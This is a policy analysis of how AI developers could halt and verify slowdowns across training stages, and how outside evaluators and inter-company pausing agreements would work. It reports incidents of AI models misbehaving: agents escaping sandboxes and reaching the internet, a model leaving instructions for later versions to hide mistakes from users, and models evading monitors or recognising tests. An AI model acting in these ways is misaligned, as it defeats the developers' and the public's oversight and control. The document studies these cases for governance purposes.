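The last measure seems the most important for pacing. Some improvements could make a model both more capable and harder to monitor. For example, if a new method let a model do most of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read written reasoning would miss most of it. A company that checked for this only after training would already have paid for the model and would be reluctant to give it up.

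A delayed start does not necessarily slow the research behind the run. If Anthropic's pretraining researchers spent the extra weeks improving their methods, the January run could produce a better model than the November one would have, making up for some of the delay. Anthropic has partly avoided this by reassigning staff as well as postponing the run. It had transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), before it moved the next hundred.

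Competitors would also find it hard to confirm that a run had not started. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's June warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

### Checkpoints during the run

Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can test it before it is finished. In its early Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as extra computing power. Another early commentary, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, favored this schedule over Anthropic's wider spacing between tests. It noted that one ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and suggested that a model's risks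 might change over a threefold increase or less.

Requiring a test at each doubling has a drawback for very large runs. If a run takes 100 days at constant speed, the last three doublings before its end fall on days 12.5, 25 and 50. The longest gap without a required test is the last 50 days, when the model is most capable. Testing after every tenth of the run would shorten the gaps to ten days.

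Thorough tests are slow because testers first fine-tune a copy to bring out the dangerous ability, then examine it with and without its safeguards. If each round took five days and training paused for it, nine rounds would add 45 days to a 100-day run. The company could instead keep training during the tests but block access to every newer copy until the results came in. It might train for five days past a limit, but nobody would have used the copies made in those days.

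Stopping a training run halfway leaves saved copies of a partly trained model. Researchers could improve the latest copy with reinforcement learning, without further pretraining. A halt should therefore cover the saved copies as well as the run, with an exception for the people testing them. The copies also remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

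A model that learns by acting can do damage before anyone has decided to use it. To address this danger after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then allowed smaller work under stricter controls, and let a large run resume on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs. Restarting small runs first is sensible because a mistake in the new safeguards does less harm there.

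Even so, OpenAI had to stop again 23 days after restarting the large run, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of July's. But the standards it had set in August still left at least one way for a model to reach the internet.

OpenAI asked for better evidence before the second restart. It set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. According to results quoted in The Tribune, the agents found badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also escaped from sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers that should have separated them. OpenAI made repairs and cut off internet access, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use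 of its frontier models on 1 October.

This is a much better condition for restarting than a list of completed improvements, because an attack can show that the improvements do not work. OpenAI concluded only that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a difficult route may remain. METR and Redwood had reported further flaws from a separate review, and had not verified the repairs that OpenAI told them it had made.

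OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. This did no obvious harm, since no other company was known to be waiting. But if a competitor had paused alongside OpenAI, it could have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained. Companies that pause together would need to tell each other before any of them resumes.

Anthropic's pause of its higher-risk environments was a more targeted halt. A company can, for example, stop training a model on tasks that involve breaking into systems but keep training it on spreadsheet tasks. The company loses less this way, so staff may be more willing to order such a halt on weak evidence. But the model can still learn useful parts of the skill from other tasks. An agent that gets better at finding errors in ordinary code will probably also get better at finding errors it can exploit.

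A halt at this stage also lets pretraining continue. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, as Pachocki argues, then a company that stops only reinforcement learning could have a stronger base model when it resumes. It might then make much of the progress it had held back within a few weeks. A long halt would therefore have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

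### Internal deployment

Release rules often apply only weakly to a company's own use of a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers models it has deployed to outsiders. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

After testing its systems retrospectively, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its customers' models at the time would have prevented the summer's Hugging Face attack, but the agents were running without them. A company could require every model its staff use to have at least the safeguards that its customers' models have, and require written applications for exceptions. Researchers would still sometimes need to switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, but they would first have to show that the surrounding systems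 could contain it.

A stopping point at internal deployment would require a company to issue its full safety report on the day the first employees get access, even if only the board and outside evaluators could read it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the models that replaced GPT-6.1, covers internal deployment, but OpenAI published it on 17 November, the day customers got the models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card rates the new models High for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical, and reports that they were more aware of being tested and, in some tests, better at evading monitoring. These findings bear most directly on what the models might do inside OpenAI, where they could affect the training of their successors.

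Amodei's November essay also mentions a halt at this stage. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to a Reuters report in The Standard of Hong Kong. "Full" suggests that some employees had the model earlier, and how much the delay slowed development depends heavily on who they were. Internal access usually spreads from a few researchers to the whole staff, and then to automated agents working with little supervision. If the researchers who build the next model are among the first users, delaying everyone else's access hardly slows development. A company could give the model first to those who test and secure it, and to capabilities researchers last. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short version of this.

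If a company withholds a new model from its staff, they can still use the previous one, so research loses only the extra speed the new model would have added. Withholding the model also does not make it harder to steal.

### Limited and general release

When OpenAI launched the first Astra model, it limited access to at least the model's most dangerous abilities. It had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In one evaluation, Astra found and exploited two unknown flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. OpenAI planned to give the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then to more defenders, while ordinary customers got a version that refuses such work.

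Two results that OpenAI published show how much evidence can inform such a decision, and how much that evidence leaves uncertain. The first concerned jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Protection against repeated attempts would depend heavily on OpenAI's other safeguards, including classifiers that check requests and monitoring of riskier accounts.

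In the second test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and left openings for them to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging because Astra is the more capable attacker, but models are getting better at recognising tests, which weakens the evidence. A limited release can add evidence from real use, where there are fewer signs of a test, provided the company reads the logs before it widens access.

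General release is the last stage. After it, a company can still withdraw access if customers use the model through its servers, but a halt has no effect on copies of the model's weights (its learned parameters) that customers have already downloaded.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage. In late September the company said it wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 across ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its interface for developers (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI deserves credit for withholding a product that was almost ready. Its customers waited for a better model, but GPT-6.2 came out 47 days after training resumed, so the wait is little evidence that OpenAI developed its models any more slowly.

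Musk agreed with Amodei but did not outline a policy of his own. A company that also agrees might prefer to slow only this last stage, by continuing its research and withholding the results. Criminals could then not use the newest models, competitors could not train on those models' answers, and other companies would feel less pressure to release their own in response. Over time the company would also earn less and could buy fewer chips.

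Everything that happens before release would continue, including the work that led to the July attack. Research might even speed up. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 40 percent for research. If withholding a new model let it move a quarter of the customer share to research, its research computing would rise from 40 to 55 percent of the total, an increase of more than a third. The gain would probably be smaller, because most customers would keep using the older models. The public would also know less about the company's models. If it finished a model every three months and withheld each for nine, its staff would be working with models three generations ahead of anything outsiders could test.

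Anthropic paused general releases and also delayed internal deployment and pretraining, which avoids much of this problem. According to Eadicicco, Amodei called the delays costly.

### What a halt costs

The simplest cost to work out is that of idle chips. If 100,000 chips stand idle for 14 days, and an hour of one chip costs 2 dollars, the bill is

100,000 × 14 × 24 × $2 = $67.2 million.

The hourly price of $2 is an assumption, and each extra dollar adds $33.6 million. OpenAI has given no dollar figure for its September pause, saying only that it came "at a real competitive cost".

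Anthropic's prospectus provides a rough check on the first estimate using real spending. The company has to pay $69.8 billion within a year, mostly for computing power, which is about $191 million a day, or $2.7 billion over fourteen days. This is close to the most a two-week halt could waste, because it assumes Anthropic switches everything off, including the computers that serve its customers, and it counts money spent on equipment that will last for years. If a halted run used a tenth of the total, two weeks would cost about $270 million, which is four times the first estimate but small compared with the company's cash reserves.

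Chips do not have to stand idle. If the company moves a share m of them to other work, and an hour of that work is worth a fraction v of what the chip costs, the loss becomes

chips × hours × price × (1 − m × v).

Moving 80 percent of the chips to work worth half their cost cuts the loss from $67.2 million to $40.3 million. If that work is worth their full cost, the loss falls to $13.4 million.

Whether the halt slows progress also depends on how the company uses the freed chips. Using them to serve customers or run safety tests saves money without advancing capabilities. The company could recover more of its loss by running hundreds of small experiments in how to train better models, but that would produce the progress the halt was supposed to delay. OpenAI's return to smaller work in August was a reasonable way to test its repairs, but over several months it would have undone part of the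 slowdown. An order to halt should therefore list the permitted uses of the freed chips.

Falling behind could easily cost a company more than leaving its chips idle. In Gan's model of the race, a 14-day delay lowers the chance of winning from 33.3 to 32.6 percent for a company that had been level with two rivals. If the prize were worth $100 billion, that drop would cost $776 million, more than 11 times the cost of the idle chips. The prize figure is invented, and so is much of the model. But if all three companies stop for the same 14 days, this cost disappears, and each company pays only for its idle chips.

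### Practising a halt

OpenAI's early framework included "safety drills", which *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed as a way to see how a company's culture would respond to an emergency. A company that has never stopped a large run on purpose does not know how long stopping would take, or what else would stop working. It could find out in stages, starting with exercises that cost almost nothing.

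1. **A decision on paper.** The officers who can order a halt get a set of logs like those that OpenAI's staff saw in May, mixed with harmless ones. They have an hour to decide what to stop.
2. **A small run.** Engineers stop a real run on a few hundred chips. They then look for anything still going, such as agents on rented cloud computers, background programs, or passwords that still work.
3. **An internal model.** The company withdraws its newest model from all staff for a day, and lists everything that breaks.
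4. **A large run, without warning.** Engineers stop it for four hours and restart it from the last saved copy.

Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models and to repair their software. The third exercise could reveal that a company's monitors run on the model it has just withdrawn, in which case the halt would switch off part of its security when it needs it most. The company would have to keep an older model ready to take over.

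The fourth exercise costs the most, though still little compared with a real emergency. If the run saves a copy every two hours, a stop at a random moment loses an hour of training on average. With 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, four idle hours and one lost hour cost $1 million, or about 1.5 percent of the cost of running the chips for two weeks.

The company should measure how quickly it detects misbehaviour as well as how quickly it shuts systems down. In July OpenAI's worst delay came before anyone gave an order, because its monitoring raised the alarm six days after the attack had ended. The drill should therefore begin with a harmless imitation of misbehaviour, such as a fake message board for agents, planted without telling the monitoring staff. The company can then record how long the staff take to notice it, how long the officers take to decide and how long the engineers take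 to stop the last process.

Companies also need to practise the restart. Someone could deliberately leave one repair unfinished and see whether the person who authorises the restart catches it. If that person approves the run after reading a summary, the company learns, without an incident, that it needs to change the procedure.

Drills cannot reproduce the pressure of a long halt. Everyone knows a four-hour stop will end, and nobody loses a customer or a bonus over it. A company could get somewhat closer to that pressure by deciding in advance which product launches it would postpone in a real halt and telling the managers responsible. It could also publish the date of its last drill and how long each step took, which would meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' demand for a tested stop. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too would still have to take the company's word for those figures.

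## Giving outside evaluators the access to check

Evaluators working inside a company could check whether it had stopped a training run, which its rivals cannot do. Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. How much they could tell rivals depends on what they are allowed to see and publish.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

Outside evaluators who test a model before release usually get it when it is nearly finished. OpenAI has given outside groups early copies of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long unsupervised tasks. These tests can find a dangerous ability in time to delay a launch, but they are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in settings they didn't cover. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood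 Research said it was very difficult to generalize results far beyond the settings tested.

An embedded evaluator would be present during training and could inspect the tasks, the scoring and the agents' logs. Such an evaluator might have understood the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Some faults may be visible only during training. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reportedly found that the model was leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. A tester who received only the finished model would have had to guess that these instructions existed.

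Evaluators could also compare what a company promises with what its staff do. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators would follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, and talk to employees. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator would find the date training ended and look up who used the model in the next two weeks, and for what.

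Outside evaluators would also report incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the July attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. An evaluator with access to the company's incident records could judge whether that count is fair.

### The terms to settle

In early October the companies and the evaluators were still arguing about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions,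 and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who has watched them train their best model could take the method to a rival. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the facts a company most wants to protect may also be the ones that show how dangerous its model is. For example, a new training method that makes models improve much faster is both a trade secret and a reason for concern.

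METR published its own proposals on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced the next day. The table compares those terms with the ones OpenAI agreed in November with Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

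| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Selected models, saved copies, training data and monitoring records |
| What they may not see | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or commercial reasons |
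| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, which OpenAI cannot cut simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion |
| Reply to a redaction | METR may dispute it publicly | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions |

Neither team's published terms give it the power to stop anything. If METR thinks a training run is unsafe and Anthropic disagrees, METR can publish its view, but this public warning may come too late for a run that lasts a few weeks. The outside supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could halt such a run, and there is good reason to put that power in the contract from the start.

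### Anthropic's evaluators

The six METR staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds model architecture because METR also works with its competitors, but says it will try to share it when a risk question requires it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team does not share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

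Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate one narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In October Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose staff would have an obvious interest in how AI companies contain their agents.

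Anthropic's first choice, announced on 18 September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" in building capacity for this kind of evaluation over five years, so the figure is not the price of a contract. Accenture describes its share more broadly, as investment in AI safety. If both companies follow through, together they will spend an average of at least $400 million a year, but neither has said how much of that will pay for people inside Anthropic.

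Faculty's access was still more limited than METR's in October, and Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. This is a cautious way to start with a new partner, but it means that Faculty, the evaluator with by far the most money behind it, has less freedom to publish than METR, a non-profit that accepts no fee.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

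- **Apollo Research** will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing does not bring such behaviour out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose what to investigate within that run, using saved copies of the model, agents' logs and monitoring records.
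- **Transluce**, a non-profit, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

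These agreements give much less than the employee-like access that Altman promised. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. The two have preliminarily agreed to a wider test of the monitors but have not settled its scope.

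OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase that also serves its commitments under the White House Accord. They are useful in that role because the questions are good and the evaluators are credible. But a series of short projects is a poor way to check a slowdown, since a company could postpone whatever it wanted to hide until the evaluators had left.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the July attack. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they thought they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports both accounts. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders.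 Even if OpenAI's account is right, staff who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and an embedded evaluator depends heavily on what staff choose to mention.

Google and Meta have given outside evaluators access for a shorter exercise. For a report in May, both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. SpaceXAI did not take part. The four companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report.

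### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

The most thorough outside assessment of a frontier developer's pace of progress came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The comparison covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check.

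METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute, headcount, staff use of AI and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The table gives the estimates relevant to the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the lower figure from Anthropic's own safety report on its Haiku 5.5 model.

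| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

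METR got a higher figure than the Haiku report because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. It offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The first explanation would weaken the finding considerably.

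METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, but called this guess very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, a pace that has doubled would have reached only 1.2 times the old one without AI. Staff still do the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people gave quick answers and a faster researcher may still have to wait for computers or colleagues.

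METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, added that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

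His reason is plausible. If a particular use of AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could speed up the whole industry. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given cut serves. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A second opinion would be worthwhile because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

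The study also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Only someone who had read both versions could have shown how much more certain the public one was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

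McCandlish said that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before Anthropic promised to admit them. In his full statement, which ETV Bharat published in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy.

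### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide how much to show them. An evaluator that annoys a company may lose future access, which would leave it with little to evaluate. This dependence on access may do more harm than dependence on fees, because it also affects organisations that take no fee.

Accenture has the clearest financial conflict. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses the conflict). Accenture would not meet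 that standard. The people who run the joint business have their own targets, and a harsh report on Anthropic would do little to help them meet those targets, even though Accenture could argue that it does not need Anthropic's fees because its revenue is about $70 billion a year.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer could still influence how Goodfire writes about OpenAI.

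METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they have given it free use of their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors can also create conflicts of interest, since people who have grown rich from AI companies are among the most likely to fund AI safety. An evaluator could address this by publishing the names of its large donors and their holdings in the companies it assesses.

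People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR. She told TIME in 2024 (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she left partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests for AI, and that she could press for safety more effectively from outside. Experience inside a frontier developer is very useful in this work, and few people have it. Movement in the other direction is probably the greater danger, because an evaluator may hope to be hired by the company he is reporting on. A ban on taking such a job for a year or two would reduce that danger.

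METR's record is the best answer to the charge that it is too close to the companies. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate, and that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. In November, just as Anthropic was about to sell shares, METR said that the August report understated the acceleration. But both times it agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk. The finding about acceleration also wasn't very awkward for Anthropic, because its chief executive had been saying much the same since September. It would be a harder test of METR's independence to conclude that a model was too dangerous to use when Anthropic wanted to use it.

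Even a fully independent team might be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right about a full audit, but six people could do much better with a narrow question, such as whether a particular run had stopped.

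Anthropic says it would prefer the state or a pooled fund to pay evaluators. That would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but the company would still control which evaluators got access. Evaluators could criticise the company safely only if somebody else appointed them, for a fixed term that the company could not cut short.

### Showing a rival that a company has slowed

A company deciding whether to stay paused needs to know whether its competitor is still training, and it has to allow for the possibility that the competitor is lying. That requires different evidence from what a member of the public would need to judge whether a model is safe. With the access they have today, evaluators could answer only some of the company's questions.

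| Claim to check | Evidence needed | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| A known run has stopped | Training logs, saved copies, interviews | Yes, with enough access |
| Researchers are not using a new model | Records of who used it and for what | Probably, at Anthropic |
| Less compute is going to capabilities research | A list of all chips and what each is doing | Partly |
| Models are improving more slowly | Scores of unreleased models over time | Only for large changes |
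| There are no hidden runs | Access to every place the company could train | No |

METR's study shows how imprecise measured progress is, even though it looks like the most direct evidence. After 11 weeks of access, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress was between 1.5 and 2.8 times its old rate. If the true figure had been 1.9 and the company had then slowed by a fifth, the new rate of about 1.5 would still be within that range. A six-week delay would be even harder to detect in the scores.

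Compute is easier to count, but the count has to be nearly complete. Suppose a company has a million chips and a normal frontier run uses 100,000 of them for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. An evaluator who could account for 97 percent of the chips would leave 30,000 unexplained, enough to complete a frontier run in 333 days.

Random checks could close much of that gap. If the hidden run used 3 percent of the chips, an evaluator who inspected random chips at random times would have about a 5 percent chance of missing it after 100 checks (0.97^100). A run using 0.3 percent of the chips would take about 1,000 checks to detect with the same confidence. The evaluator would need to be able to check any chip without notice and to tell capabilities training from safety research or customer work. Because the company could mislabel its workloads, the evaluator would need to read the code on at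 least some of the machines.

Random checks don't cover chips the evaluator doesn't know about. A company could rent such chips through a subsidiary or train in another firm's data centre. Purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use would help to find them, and a listed company has to disclose its largest commitments to investors. But the search would need accountants as well as AI researchers, and none of the evaluation work described for Anthropic or OpenAI clearly includes such a search.

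The evaluator then has to report its findings to the rival. Sharing the logs would reveal trade secrets, so it could instead answer a few questions fixed in advance, such as whether any run above a certain size had started since a given date. The answers would reveal little about how the company trains its models, but the rival could not check them. It would have to trust the evaluator as much as readers of METR's redacted report have to trust METR.

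The companies could trust each other more easily if the same organisation worked inside both and applied the same definitions. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, though with very different access at each. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but nobody would have seen inside both companies. An evaluator could address this by keeping separate teams that share only their answers to the agreed questions.

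A hidden run is hard to keep secret mainly because many people have to work on it. If 50 engineers knew about one, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of telling an evaluator, the chance that at least one would tell is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). That chance would be higher if evaluators could interview engineers privately and lower if engineers feared dismissal. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an engineer tells its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. A rival would then know that something was in dispute, but not whether it was a hidden run.

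## Writing an agreement between companies

Evidence that a rival is still training is most useful if the companies have agreed beforehand what each must do and what happens to one that breaks the agreement. In early December 2026 they had no such agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, said that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement. Even earlier, on 3 September, the state lawmakers who led the drafting of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California had asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it, according to the California State Senate. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

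### The coordinated pausing scheme

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is probably the most detailed public design for such an agreement. It proposes a five-step scheme in which all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model.

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons.
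2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and postpones any runs it had scheduled. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft and finds out why it failed. It then makes the model safer or adds controls, preferably with an outside body overseeing the work.
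5. Companies resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Unlike a moratorium, the scheme stops work only after a model fails. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare because they are intrusive, but did not specify how bad a result must be to trigger one or which models count as similar. They were also unsure whether companies should stop related research or only stop publishing it, though they warned that research during a pause could lead to a sudden leap in capability afterwards.

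### Public pressure, contract, auditor or law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the companies.

| | Public pressure | Contract | Shared auditor | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Developers or outsiders | An auditor | The shared auditor | An auditor |
| Who tells the others | The developer, by publishing | The developer | The auditor | The regulator |
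| Who checks that work stopped | Only whistleblowers and the public | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who decides on a restart | Each developer alone | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Public pressure is the easiest option to arrange, but they like it least because a company can choose tests that its models will pass. The pledges that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 relied on public pressure. The companies agreed to set risk thresholds, and might have to halt models they could not make safe. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported doubts that the companies would keep their word without legislation. None of them promised to do anything when another company's model failed.

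Under a contract, developers would agree to test, notify, pause, monitor one another, and pay a penalty for any breach. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes. Alaga and Schuett doubted that companies would sign, and noted that a company could pay the fine and carry on. Critics add that rivals have little business reason to enforce the penalties against each other and may quietly drop them.

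Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor was close to the best balance of usefulness and feasibility. One organisation would run the same tests at every company, tell the other companies when one failed, and decide when work could resume. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could fill this role. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has given it the power to stop the other's training.

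The main published criticism is that auditing is profitable, so competitors would soon enter the market and a developer could hire whichever auditor was most lenient. An auditor that ordered a pause might also face a lawsuit from its own client over lost profits. The prediction that there would be several auditors has largely come true, as Anthropic and OpenAI announced work with six outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Developers could still prevent most shopping for lenient auditors by having every auditor use the same tests and letting someone else assign auditors to companies.

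Alaga and Schuett think a legal duty would bring the highest compliance. It would also give elected governments a part in the decision. But laws take time to pass, and the companies could lobby to weaken them.

### Members and the work they stop

The simplest membership clause lists the companies by name. The agreement could take effect once, say, four of the five had signed, so that the first to sign would not be bound alone. Smaller companies could join early and take on duties only when their models reached a set level, since signing would probably be easier before they had much to lose. The clause should cover subsidiaries and models built for a single private client, which rivals might otherwise never hear about.

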